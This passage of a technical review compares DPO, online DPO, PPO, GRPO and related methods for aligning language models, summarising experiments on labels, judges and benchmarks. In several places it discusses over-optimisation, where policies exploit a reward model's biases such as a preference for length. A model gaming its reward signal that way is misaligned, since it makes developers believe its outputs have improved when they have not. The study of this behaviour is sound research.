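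The number of labels needed then grows as $R_{\max}^7 d/\varepsilon^2$. For a range of 10 points, the $R_{\max}^7$ factor is 10 million, which is a large improvement but still much too large for planning a training run. The main proof also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in $d$ known features.

The gains were modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using the same reward model to label preferences and evaluate the results. Win rates on held-out prompts were 72.4% for iterative DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, which used a different judge, their length-adjusted scores were 36.1, 38.2 and 40.1 respectively. The two exploration methods, XPO and SE-POPO, produced slightly longer responses. The tested version of SE-POPO omitted part of the bonus because sampling responses for it was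 too slow.

A separate test supports the point about opponents more directly. In iterative DPO, the rewards of the model's outputs barely changed between the second and third rounds when one response in each pair came from the initial model, but they kept changing when both came from the latest policy. But Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration when β is small. SE-POPO's slowly changing opponent is a compromise between these two approaches.

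### Bad labels, over-optimisation and length

Exploration requires someone to judge the untried responses. Without new labels, it is safer to be pessimistic and assume that responses outside the data are worse than estimated. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) proposes DPO-COV, which combines pessimism with a noise variable for each preference pair and a penalty on length. The noise variable lets training treat some labels as corrupted instead of distorting the reward to fit them. Three coefficients set the strength of these corrections, and certain settings recover ordinary DPO.

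The paper also adds the same corrections to the reward-model approach and proves that the offline versions of both approaches have the same optimal policies. In theory, then, a developer doesn't need a separate reward model to guard against these faults. The equivalence holds for exact solutions, so it has the same weakness as the original equivalence between DPO and RLHF.

### What the theorems leave out

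Most of these results describe a policy that exactly minimises its loss. Nika and colleagues analyse gradient descent, but only for linear rewards and policies. In their bounds, DPO needs about 1/β times as many steps as reward-model fitting for the same proportional reduction in error, or ten times as many at β = 0.1. Nobody has a comparable result for a large neural network, where the starting weights, learning rate and stopping point affect the final policy.

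The online theorems also apply to a different procedure from the usual one. In each round, XPO refits the policy to all the labelled pairs collected so far. SE-POPO does the same within each block of rounds, but starts a new collection when the opponent changes. Guo and colleagues' version of online DPO updates the policy once on each batch and then moves on to new pairs, so the policy can lose what it learned from earlier comparisons.

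The assumption about labels may matter most. Suppose a short answer is truly better than a long one by 0.5 points, but a language-model judge adds a point for length. The judge then prefers the long answer 62% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that writes each answer half the time, the optimal policy for these labels favours the long answer by odds of about 148 to 1. More pairs make that result more certain, and better coverage does not change it. DPO-COV's length penalty could correct this bias if its strength were right, but allowing for occasional corrupted labels would not, because the judge consistently favours length. Exploration could increase the error by finding responses that the judge overrates even more.

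## Controlled experiments on why online training does better

Theory offers several possible reasons why online training does better, but comparing two finished models can't show which of them are right. Separating the reasons takes many runs with small variations, and collecting human judgements for each run would cost too much. Some researchers have therefore replaced people with a large "golden" judge model, which they train on human comparisons and whose judgements they treat as correct. They use the judge to relabel a whole dataset, train smaller models on the new labels, and then grade the results with the same judge.

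The judge can grade any number of responses, so researchers can change one factor and measure the effect directly. They can also check how often a smaller reward model is wrong, which is hard when people disagree about the right answer.

The grades reflect the judge's preferences, though, rather than people's, so a policy that learns to satisfy the judge's biases counts as improved. A reward model may also fit the judge's labels more easily than those of many people who disagree with one another, which would favour methods that train one. These experiments are good evidence about which procedure makes better use of the same labels, but weak evidence about how much difference a user would notice.

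### Quality against distance from the starting model

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used a judge with 11 billion parameters and policies with 770 million. They trained on four datasets: summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Their loss was identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO. If $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the winner and loser, IPO minimises

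$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\rho_w-\rho_l-m)^2\right],$$

where $m$ is a fixed target margin. DPO always gains a little from pushing a pair further apart, whereas IPO stops at the target.

The offline runs used the relabelled pairs directly. In the online runs, the policy generated new pairs, and a "proxy" preference model with 770 million parameters was used to pick the winners. The proxy was trained on the same relabelled pairs, so both sets of runs relied on the same information about the judge's preferences. But only the online runs used fresh responses and a separately trained preference model.

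Tang and colleagues measured quality at many points during training by the policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts. They plotted this win rate against the policy's KL divergence from the supervised starting model. Different settings move a policy away from that model at different speeds, so the plot allows comparison at equal KL divergence. The comparison does not control for computation, and online training uses more.

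On all four datasets, win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps improving on its training signal after it has stopped improving by the judge's ratings. In the online runs, the proxy supplying that signal became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less like those in the proxy's training data. The offline runs had no proxy, but they were fitting a finite set of pairs that became less informative about the responses the policy was now producing.

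At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on every dataset. The difference was larger on the summarisation and helpfulness datasets than on the other two. Poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the difference, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline but used one fixed configuration online.

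### The same data in a different order

Online training may do better simply because it sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 4,000 batches of 32 labelled pairs from an online run. An offline learner that starts from the same model and trains on these batches in their original order repeats the online run exactly. They then shuffled the pairs. The shuffled dataset contains the same prompts, responses and labels, but most pairs no longer come from the current policy at the time it trains on them.

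Offline training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. Coverage, as the earlier theory defines it, is therefore not enough to explain the gap between online and offline training. Light shuffling made no difference, and only heavy shuffling lowered performance. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that somewhat stale samples can work about as well as fresh ones.

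The proxy preference model had labelled every pair in the shuffled data, so the offline learner had that model's labels for all the responses the online policy had written. It still did worse than the online learner on most datasets. This result is relevant to the claim, discussed below, that the separate model is the main reason for the gap.

The result depends on the loss function. Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler method that raises the probability of the winner and ignores the loser. With this method, shuffled data closely matched online training. Order seems to matter mainly when training also lowers the probability of losers. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the policy often generates moves that probability to its other likely responses, while lowering the probability of one it never generates has less predictable effects.

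Low-quality responses in the original dataset might also explain why offline training did worse. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policies, which had very high win rates, to generate both responses in each pair, and the golden judge labelled them. These pairs had better responses than the original dataset and correct labels by definition. Offline training on them produced policies that were only slightly better than the supervised model and far worse than the policies that had generated the data. In DPO-style theory, the trained policy should improve on the one that generated its data, but this assumes that the data cover every possible response.

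Two further datasets suggest that offline learning works better when the data include responses that the learner is likely to write at the start of training. The first paired responses from the supervised starting model with responses from a policy 800 updates into online training, and the second paired responses from policies at 800 and 4,000 updates. Both had a clear contrast between the responses in each pair, but only the first included responses that the learner was likely to write at the start, and offline learning worked much better on it.

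On two of the three datasets tested, the gap between online training and training on shuffled data shrank considerably as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank more slowly and did not close. These curves don't show whether it would close in much larger models.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also rank responses by comparing their implicit rewards. Offline policies learned to pick the judge's preferred response in 60% to 70% of the original pairs. Online policies stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing, but generated better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with response quality.

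An offline policy can keep improving on one fixed set of response pairs, whereas an online policy gets a new set as soon as it has made progress on the last. The online policy therefore never has to rank any fixed set well, and instead repeatedly shifts probability towards the better of the responses it currently writes. Tang and colleagues found that neither kind of policy ranked its own responses significantly better than chance, so none was close to the theoretical optimum, which would rank them correctly.

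An offline policy can learn to rank winning responses above losing ones without making the winners more probable, as long as the losers' probability falls further. In all the runs, the winning responses in the original dataset became less probable than they had been under the supervised model, and their probability fell most in the offline runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this kind of fall likelihood displacement, and considers it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner, such as paraphrases of it. The paper also found catastrophic cases, even when training used a single prompt and one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) measured the fall on held-out test data as well, so it is not limited to the training pairs.

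*Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that when preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, that probability goes to responses outside the dataset. This shift need not hurt an online policy. Earlier preferred responses may become less likely because the policy now generates better ones. If it starts to generate worse ones, the next batch will include them and the annotator can rank them lower.

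Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) show this drift clearly in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*. Their policy turns a request such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that set a loudspeaker's equaliser. Instead of training a reward model, they used about 90,000 yes-or-no reactions from listeners to build a fixed map of how well each setting satisfies each request. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often the output was a valid pair of numbers. With β = 0.5, offline DPO produced valid output 81% of the time in the smaller model and 69% in the larger. With β = 0.1, the rates fell to 47% and 0%. GRPO produced valid output every time in both models at both values of β.

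The offline pairs could include malformed outputs as rejected responses, but only of kinds that the starting model already produced. During GRPO training, the reward function gave new kinds of malformed output the lowest score as they appeared. This comparison also changes the algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the value of fresh outputs as well as the shuffling test does. A weak KL constraint doesn't explain every failure, since the larger DPO model produced valid output only 10% of the time even with β = 1.

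### What a separate preference model adds

Swamy and colleagues dispute the conclusion that on-policy samples have value in themselves, and their information argument applies here too. Yet in their summarisation experiments, online DPO still did better than offline DPO with the same loss, settings, starting model and number of updates. Extra samples don't seem to help merely by making optimisation easier, since nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the results.

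In another of their tests, the supervised model generated every response in the dataset and GPT-4o labelled the pairs. A round of online DPO starting from the supervised model only matched offline DPO, since both learned from the same kind of response. But a round of online DPO starting from the policy that offline DPO had trained still improved that policy. This agrees with the dataset tests of Tang and colleagues, in which fresh responses added little while the old ones still resembled the policy's output, and more once they no longer did.

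Tang and colleagues found that the proxy ranked responses more accurately than policies of the same size, but did not test online training with a less accurate labeller. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran that test in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. Their golden judge, a reward model built on Mistral-7B, relabelled single-turn conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The separate preference model started from the same supervised checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs.

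Zhang, Zhou and Cai ran iterative DPO for three rounds. In each, the policy generated eight responses per prompt for a third of the prompts, the preference model selected the best and worst, and DPO trained on those pairs. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO at both model sizes. To find out why, they also ran a version that used a policy's implicit rewards to select the pairs, and they developed DP3O, an offline method that learns from the separate preference model's evaluations of the old responses.

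DP3O replaces DPO's certainty about each label with a softer target. If the preference model gives the labelled winner a probability $\hat p$ of being preferred, and the policy's implicit rewards give it $p_\theta$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\right],\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p.$$

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With α = 0.5 and $\hat p$ = 0.6, the target is 0.8. Training widens the gap between the two responses until the policy predicts an 80% preference, and narrows it if the prediction exceeds 80%.

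These methods can separate the two questions that comparisons of online and offline training usually mix up. The table gives results for the 2.8-billion-parameter policy. Each figure is the average of two win rates, one against the supervised model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Fresh responses? | Separate preference model? | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
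| Offline DPO | No | No | 63.3% |
| Iterative DPO, labelled by implicit rewards | Yes | No | 66.8% |
| DP3O | No | Yes | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | Yes | 72.7% |

Fresh responses alone added 3.5 points, the separate model alone added 4.7, and together they added 9.4. Both seem to help, and the separate model helps somewhat more. The split is only approximate because iterative DPO also picks the best and worst of eight responses, and DP3O gains something from its soft targets whatever their source. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai used the same soft targets in iterative training, the win rate rose by another 1.6 points, to 74.3%.

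DP3O took 1.55 hours to train, 42% less than the 2.67 hours for iterative DPO, while offline DPO took 0.92 hours. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the performance of DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but in this experiment DP3O closed only half the performance gap between offline and iterative DPO. Softening every label by the same amount did worse than ordinary DPO, so DP3O's benefit probably comes from the preference model's estimate of which pairs are close.

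The separate model was more accurate than the implicit rewards at picking the best and worst responses from sets of 2 to 16. This comparison may overstate the difference. The main text describes the optimisation settings as the same, but according to the appendix, the preference model's learning rate was ten times the policy's.

A second experiment measured how often different labellers agreed with a prompted language model, which served as the true judge. The separate preference model agreed with it on 82.4% of pairs. A small language model asked to act as judge agreed on 52.2%, and on 68.3% after training for the task. Policies trained with DP3O on labels from these three sources beat the supervised model 77.1%, 70.4% and 74.8% of the time, respectively. More accurate labellers produced better policies, as expected, but it is odd that a judge barely better than chance produced a win rate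 of 70%. Beating the supervised model may be too easy a test to measure label quality well.

Swamy and colleagues propose that a separate reward model learns more from the same pairs because judging is simpler than generating. Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest a related reason, that implicit rewards are too flexible. They assigned winners at random and trained both kinds of model for three epochs with the same settings. The implicit rewards memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and their loss on real preferences rose. The separate model's loss stayed at the level of guessing on both. With enough training, a separate model of this size could presumably memorise the labels too, so the experiment shows how readily each model fits noise, not the limit of what it can represent. An implicit reward may change faster during training because it adds up changes over hundreds of tokens.

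### When the labeller is wrong

The benefit of fresh responses depends on the quality of their labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai tested this by randomly flipping training labels. Flipping 30% shrinks the average margin by which labels favour the better response to 40% of its original size, and flipping 45% shrinks it to 10%. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO beat the supervised model in 67% of comparisons, about the same as offline DPO. With 45% flipped, offline DPO won 52% of comparisons and iterative DPO won 17%.

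The iterative policy got worse in every round, from 24% to 19% to 17%. A poor preference model does more damage here than poor labels do offline, because it determines which new responses count as best and worst. DP3O, which used an equally poor model but only on the old responses, stayed at 54%.

A labeller's training matters as well as its size. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared two labellers for a 3-billion-parameter policy: a weak language model and a dedicated reward model, each with half a billion parameters. Online training with the language model did much worse than online DPO with the reward model.

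In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a case where online DPO did not help even with a strong reward model. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and scored its responses with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on English preferences. Their offline version raised the average score on seven Danish benchmarks by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model, and its scores varied more.

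They blame a feedback loop in which the online policy is trained on the reward model's scores for its own changing responses, so it can find and exaggerate whatever the reward model overrates. Offline, the reward model scores the responses once, before training, so the policy cannot search for the reward model's errors.

But "offline" means something different here than it did for Tang and colleagues. For the offline version, EuroLLM generated 64 responses per prompt at the start, and the reward model selected which ones to compare. Both versions thus used a separate reward model and the policy's own responses. In the online version, the policy kept generating new responses, but with only 16 candidates per prompt. The comparison is evidence against continually generating new responses, but it doesn't test whether a policy should learn from its own responses.

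The same paper tests that second matter separately, using offline responses written by a smaller model. When EuroLLM trained on all seven languages together, it gained an average of about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with the smaller model's. In Danish alone, the smaller model's responses gave the larger gain, 1.7 points compared with 1.1. Differences of this size make it hard to conclude much from the gap between 0.6 and 0.2.

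Zhang, Basirat and Elliott did not test the feedback loop directly. If the policy were exploiting the reward model, its reward should rise while its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern with a weak reward model. The online DPO policies often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that model, while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Some of these collapses did not occur in every run of the same experiment.

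Oh and colleagues also used the Skywork reward model, with different results. After training, Skywork scored a 1.7-billion-parameter policy above its starting model only 50% to 60% of the time. A policy that had learned to exploit Skywork should have done much better. The models and tasks differ from those in *CROCO*, but the result makes a weak training signal at least as plausible an explanation as exploitation. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott call their online result suggestive, since it rests on one method, one language and a reduced number of samples.

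### Which explanations fit all three studies

Wider coverage and better responses can't explain the results of Tang and colleagues, except those on the Chat Arena data and those from the loss that ignores rejected responses. A separate preference model doesn't explain them by itself either, because it also labelled the shuffled data. It can't explain the Danish result, since both versions of the training used such a model. In the experiments of Zhang, Zhou and Cai, fresh responses brought some improvement without a separate preference model.

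Freshness alone fares no better. It made the policy worse when 45% of the labels were flipped, and brought no clear gain in Danish.

The account that fits best combines the two: new responses help as long as the labeller can rank them more reliably than the policy can. Early in online training, the labeller is accurate on what the policy writes, so each round improves the policy. As the policy's responses drift from those early ones, the labeller becomes less accurate and the gains stop, which would produce the rise and fall in Tang and colleagues' curves. A separate model helps because it starts out more accurate than the policy's implicit rewards.

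*CROCO* fits this account only with an extra assumption. Skywork picks the better response 88% of the time on a test covering 23 languages, so it is not a poor judge in general. But it may reward qualities that the Danish benchmarks, which include reading comprehension and grammar, do not measure. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott did not measure its accuracy on the responses the policy generated during training.

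A stronger test would vary the labeller's accuracy and the age of the responses independently, while keeping the same golden judge. Tang and colleagues varied the order of the data but kept the same proxy. Zhang, Zhou and Cai varied the labels but refreshed the responses on the same three-round schedule. It is therefore still unclear how accurate a labeller has to be before fresh responses are worth generating.

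## Language tasks: online DPO compared with PPO, GRPO and offline DPO

Human raters clearly preferred online DPO to offline DPO when Guo and colleagues compared the two in 2024. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best one in each set. On summaries of forum posts, they picked online DPO in 64% of comparisons and offline DPO in 8%, and called the rest ties. They also preferred online DPO by 59% to 20% for helpfulness and 60% to 4% for harmlessness. Two other direct losses also did better online on the summaries, IPO by 65% to 4% and SLiC, which ignores a pair once its margin is wide enough, by 71% to 2%.

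The raters saw the best version of each policy, which Guo and colleagues had chosen by inspection and by win rate on development prompts, so overfitting by offline DPO doesn't explain this result. In automatic tests graded by Gemini Pro, offline DPO's win rate on summaries dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO's kept rising.

A four-way test on summaries compared online and offline DPO with two policies trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The reward model for RLHF was trained on human preferences, and the one for RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) on preference labels from PaLM 2-L, which also judged pairs for online DPO. Raters preferred online DPO in 58% of comparisons, offline DPO in 7%, RLHF in 6% and RLAIF in 3%, and called the other 26% ties.

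### How much of the lead came from the judge

Offline DPO learned from the human labels in the original datasets, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's labels, so the comparison changed both the source of the labels and the age of the responses. To see how much the labelling model mattered, Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on summaries with smaller versions of PaLM 2. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each alternative, as judged by Gemini Pro.

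| Judge for online DPO | Against the supervised model | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 82% | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| PaLM 2-S | 87% | 47% | 52% | 64% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95% | 82% | 82% | 87% |

When the judge was no larger than the policy, online DPO did worse than offline DPO and tied with RLHF. Human raters scored the three closer together, giving online DPO 3.41 out of 5, offline DPO 3.46 and RLHF 3.38. Fresh responses alone were not enough for online DPO to outperform the other methods on this task. A weak judge worked better on helpfulness, where a PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as judge beat offline DPO 59% of the time. With PaLM 2-L as judge, the figure was 89%.

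The comparison with RLAIF is fairer in one respect, because PaLM 2-L supplied the preferences for both methods. In online DPO it judged each new pair, whereas RLAIF used a fixed reward model trained on its earlier judgements. Online DPO still beat RLAIF when it used the same reward model, but it won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the version that used PaLM 2-L as a live judge. Much of the lead over RLAIF therefore came from the live judge. The rest could be because the DPO update works better than reinforcement learning, or only because the reinforcement learning was less well tuned.

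Length could also explain online DPO's lead, since its responses were much longer, and people and language models often favour long ones. Guo and colleagues sorted the summaries into six groups by length and found that online DPO's had the highest average rating at any given length, so length doesn't account for the whole lead. The check isn't perfect, because a policy that usually produces long summaries may produce short ones mainly when a post is easy to summarise.

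### Scores or preferences from the same judge

A language model can compare two responses, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, or give each response a score. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of label agrees better with people, using the same three tasks and about 1,000 human comparisons from each. When Qwen2-72B, which they later used in training, scored the responses, the higher-scoring one matched the human choice in 75% of summary pairs, 73% of helpfulness pairs and 74% of harmlessness pairs. When it chose directly, it matched the human choice in 71%, 71% and 67%. Scores also agreed better with people for nearly all the other judges, though for GPT-4 on helpfulness the difference was only 0.1 percentage points.

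This comparison may slightly underrate preferences. He et al. asked for each preference with the responses in both orders and averaged the two agreement rates. Suppose a judge gives the better response a probability of 90% when it comes first but 40% when it comes second. Their method counts this as one right answer and one wrong one, or 50% agreement. Guo et al. averaged the probabilities before choosing, which would give the better response 65% and a correct label.

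He and colleagues then trained a Qwen2 policy with 7 billion parameters. Offline DPO used human preferences, online DPO used preferences from Qwen2-72B, and the other methods used scores from the same model. One of these other methods was RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, needs no value network. It compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained policies' responses with the starting model's. The table gives the win rates, with average response lengths in characters in brackets.

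| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67% (160) | 81% (275) | 78% (115) |
| Online DPO | 78% (207) | 90% (654) | 84% (45) |
| PPO | 66% (146) | 73% (185) | 82% (29) |
| RLOO | 80% (162) | 88% (379) | 85% (49) |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | 98% (409) | 88% (502) | 84% (51) |
| Direct advantage regression | 98% (250) | 93% (362) | 86% (51) |

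Online DPO and RLOO were within two points of each other on every task, although online DPO's helpful answers were over 70% longer than RLOO's. The harmless answers averaged about 45 to 50 characters for most online methods, and many of them may have been short refusals. PPO did worse than offline DPO on two of the three tasks.

Direct advantage regression (DAR), the paper's own method, is a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training raises the probability of each response in proportion to a weight:

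$$w=\min\left\{20,\ \exp\frac{A-\alpha\rho}{\alpha+\beta}\right\}.$$

Here $A$ is the response's score minus the average for its prompt, rescaled across the batch, and ρ is the response's log-ratio between the policy that generated it and the reference policy. α and β set the penalties for distance from the reference policy and the generating policy respectively. The weight rises steeply with the score and is lower for responses that have become much more probable than they were under the reference policy. In the best setting, α + β was 0.05. Leaving ρ aside, a response 0.15 above average then already reaches the cap of 20 and one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05, so the policy in effect learns to imitate its above-average responses and nearly ignores the rest.

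He et al. report that reinforcement learning methods trained on scores needed three to five times fewer annotations than direct methods trained on preferences, and conclude that scores are more informative. This seems likely, since a score also records how much better a response is. But the experiment changed both the training algorithm and the type of label, so either could explain the difference. Training online DPO on pairs chosen by the judge's scores would have separated the two effects.

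### PPO against offline and iterative DPO

PPO performed poorly in that table, but an influential 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argued that PPO was the stronger method when properly tuned. At the time, ChatGPT and Claude used PPO, while DPO held many of the best results on academic benchmarks.

Their theoretical argument extends the three-answer example, in which DPO moves 90% of the probability to an answer outside the data. They proved that any policy PPO can reach through a reward model fitted to a dataset also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but DPO has further solutions that PPO cannot reach. They then trained small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight responses. For one response missing from the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some missing responses,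 but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

The first tests on real data used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The aim was to prefer the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, PPO raised the share of safe responses from 42% to 99.5%, while offline DPO raised it to only 55%.

Much of DPO's difficulty came from a mismatch between the model and the data. The starting model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so its responses differed from those in SafeRLHF. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on SafeRLHF's safe responses before applying DPO, its safety rate reached 72%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised this to 81%. Also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 96%, but made the model's responses much less helpful.

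Iterative DPO, using a learned reward model to label new responses, matched PPO on safety, reaching 99.9%. But its helpfulness score was about −3 relative to a released model called Beaver, while PPO scored between 1.7 and 4.5 depending on the starting model.

The difference was smaller in ordinary dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO in 42% of comparisons with offline DPO and preferred offline DPO in 30%. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%. On a reward model not used in training, offline DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so refreshing the responses closed more than half the gap between offline DPO and PPO on that measure.

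PPO's clearest advantage was in programming. Test cases determined whether a program was correct, so neither PPO nor iterative DPO needed a learned reward model. The table gives the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. On the APPS benchmark, it had five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests, a set of harder competition problems, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem, screened them with the public examples, and submitted ten.

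| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | – |
| PPO, tuned | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After offline DPO training on CodeContests, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Iterative DPO made the supervised model worse on both benchmarks, even with nearly perfect labels.

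The basic version of PPO did worse than iterative DPO on APPS, but three changes put it ahead. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised the score on introductory problems from 18.0% to 38.1%, adding larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and adding a reference policy that slowly followed the trained one raised it to 44.4%. The same changes raised the dialogue score only from 0.706 to 0.718. Model size also mattered, as tuned PPO with 7 billion parameters did not improve on the supervised model. PPO can perform well, but a comparison can easily favour DPO when PPO is tuned less carefully.

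The programming test is also weak evidence about fully online DPO. Xu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem to build the pairs for APPS. If none was correct, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the winner. Many pairs therefore set someone else's program against the model's own, and DPO can separate such a pair partly by style. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts without both a correct and an incorrect response, and their results suggest that using dataset solutions may have mattered.

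### One reward model, several refresh rates

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same sources of reward throughout and varied how often they refreshed the model that generated the responses. For mathematics, they used about 261,000 problems from NuminaMath and checked the final answers with a program. For chat, they used 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat and scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an existing reward model. They built the preference pairs for offline DPO in the same way as for the other versions of DPO, except that the starting model generated all the responses.

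| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Any refreshing at all brought most of the benefit. On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points over the starting model, and the other four methods gained about 10 to 11.5. Those four are too close to rank, because the standard errors are over a point and don't include variation between training runs, only variation from repeated sampling of answers. AMC23 adds little because it is a small competition test with standard errors of about 5 points.

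The chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, use a language model to compare each response with one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval also corrects for response length. Lanchantin and colleagues ran each benchmark with two judges, an older GPT-4 model and GPT-4o.

| Method | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
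| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and judge. It also beat GRPO in three of four comparisons, but lost on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Its lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval was eight points with one judge and five with the other. These results are decent evidence that online DPO can match GRPO, but weak evidence that it is better.

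Every method on the chat task learned from Athene-RM-8B, so a better source of labels can't explain the gap between offline and online DPO. This makes the chat task a cleaner test of fresh responses than Guo and colleagues' comparison with human labels. The comparison between DPO and GRPO is also fairly clean, since both received the same scores, but GRPO learned from the size of every score, while DPO used only their ranking to pick the best and worst responses.

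The chat results can't show whether a developer should use a reward model, because online DPO used one here too. The rising response lengths suggest that the policies were partly exploiting Athene's errors. AlpacaEval's length correction removes part of that effect, but if the benchmark judges share any of Athene's other biases, all the online methods will look better than they are. The mathematics results can't show whether to use a reward model either, because every method used the answer checker instead.

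Online DPO on chat prompts alone also reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, so good results on one kind of task don't show that the model as a whole has improved. Training on chat and mathematics prompts together avoided this loss and raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3%, nearly as high as training on mathematics alone. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge, the combined model scored 57.1, compared with 50.4 after training on chat alone and 56.4 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

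On mathematics tasks, both online DPO and GRPO made the model's choice of each next token much less varied, leaving fewer alternatives to learn from. Adding a bonus for variety did not reliably prevent this. Online DPO was also prone to sudden divergence. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this by raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero.

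### When the model rarely finds the right answer

A policy can only learn from its own correct answers if it sometimes produces them. Small models often don't, which can favour offline data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO reached 32.5% accuracy, slightly below the best offline methods, while using 46 times as much compute. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 58.0%, ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 54.4% and ordinary DPO at 49.8%.

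The same study tested 20 variants of the DPO loss, with five training runs each. Only SimPO differed significantly from ordinary DPO, and it performed worse. The choice between online and offline training therefore mattered more than the exact form of the offline loss. All the methods performed nearly the same outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, their scores on GSM8K varied by 19 points, but their averages on three general reasoning tests differed by less than half a point.

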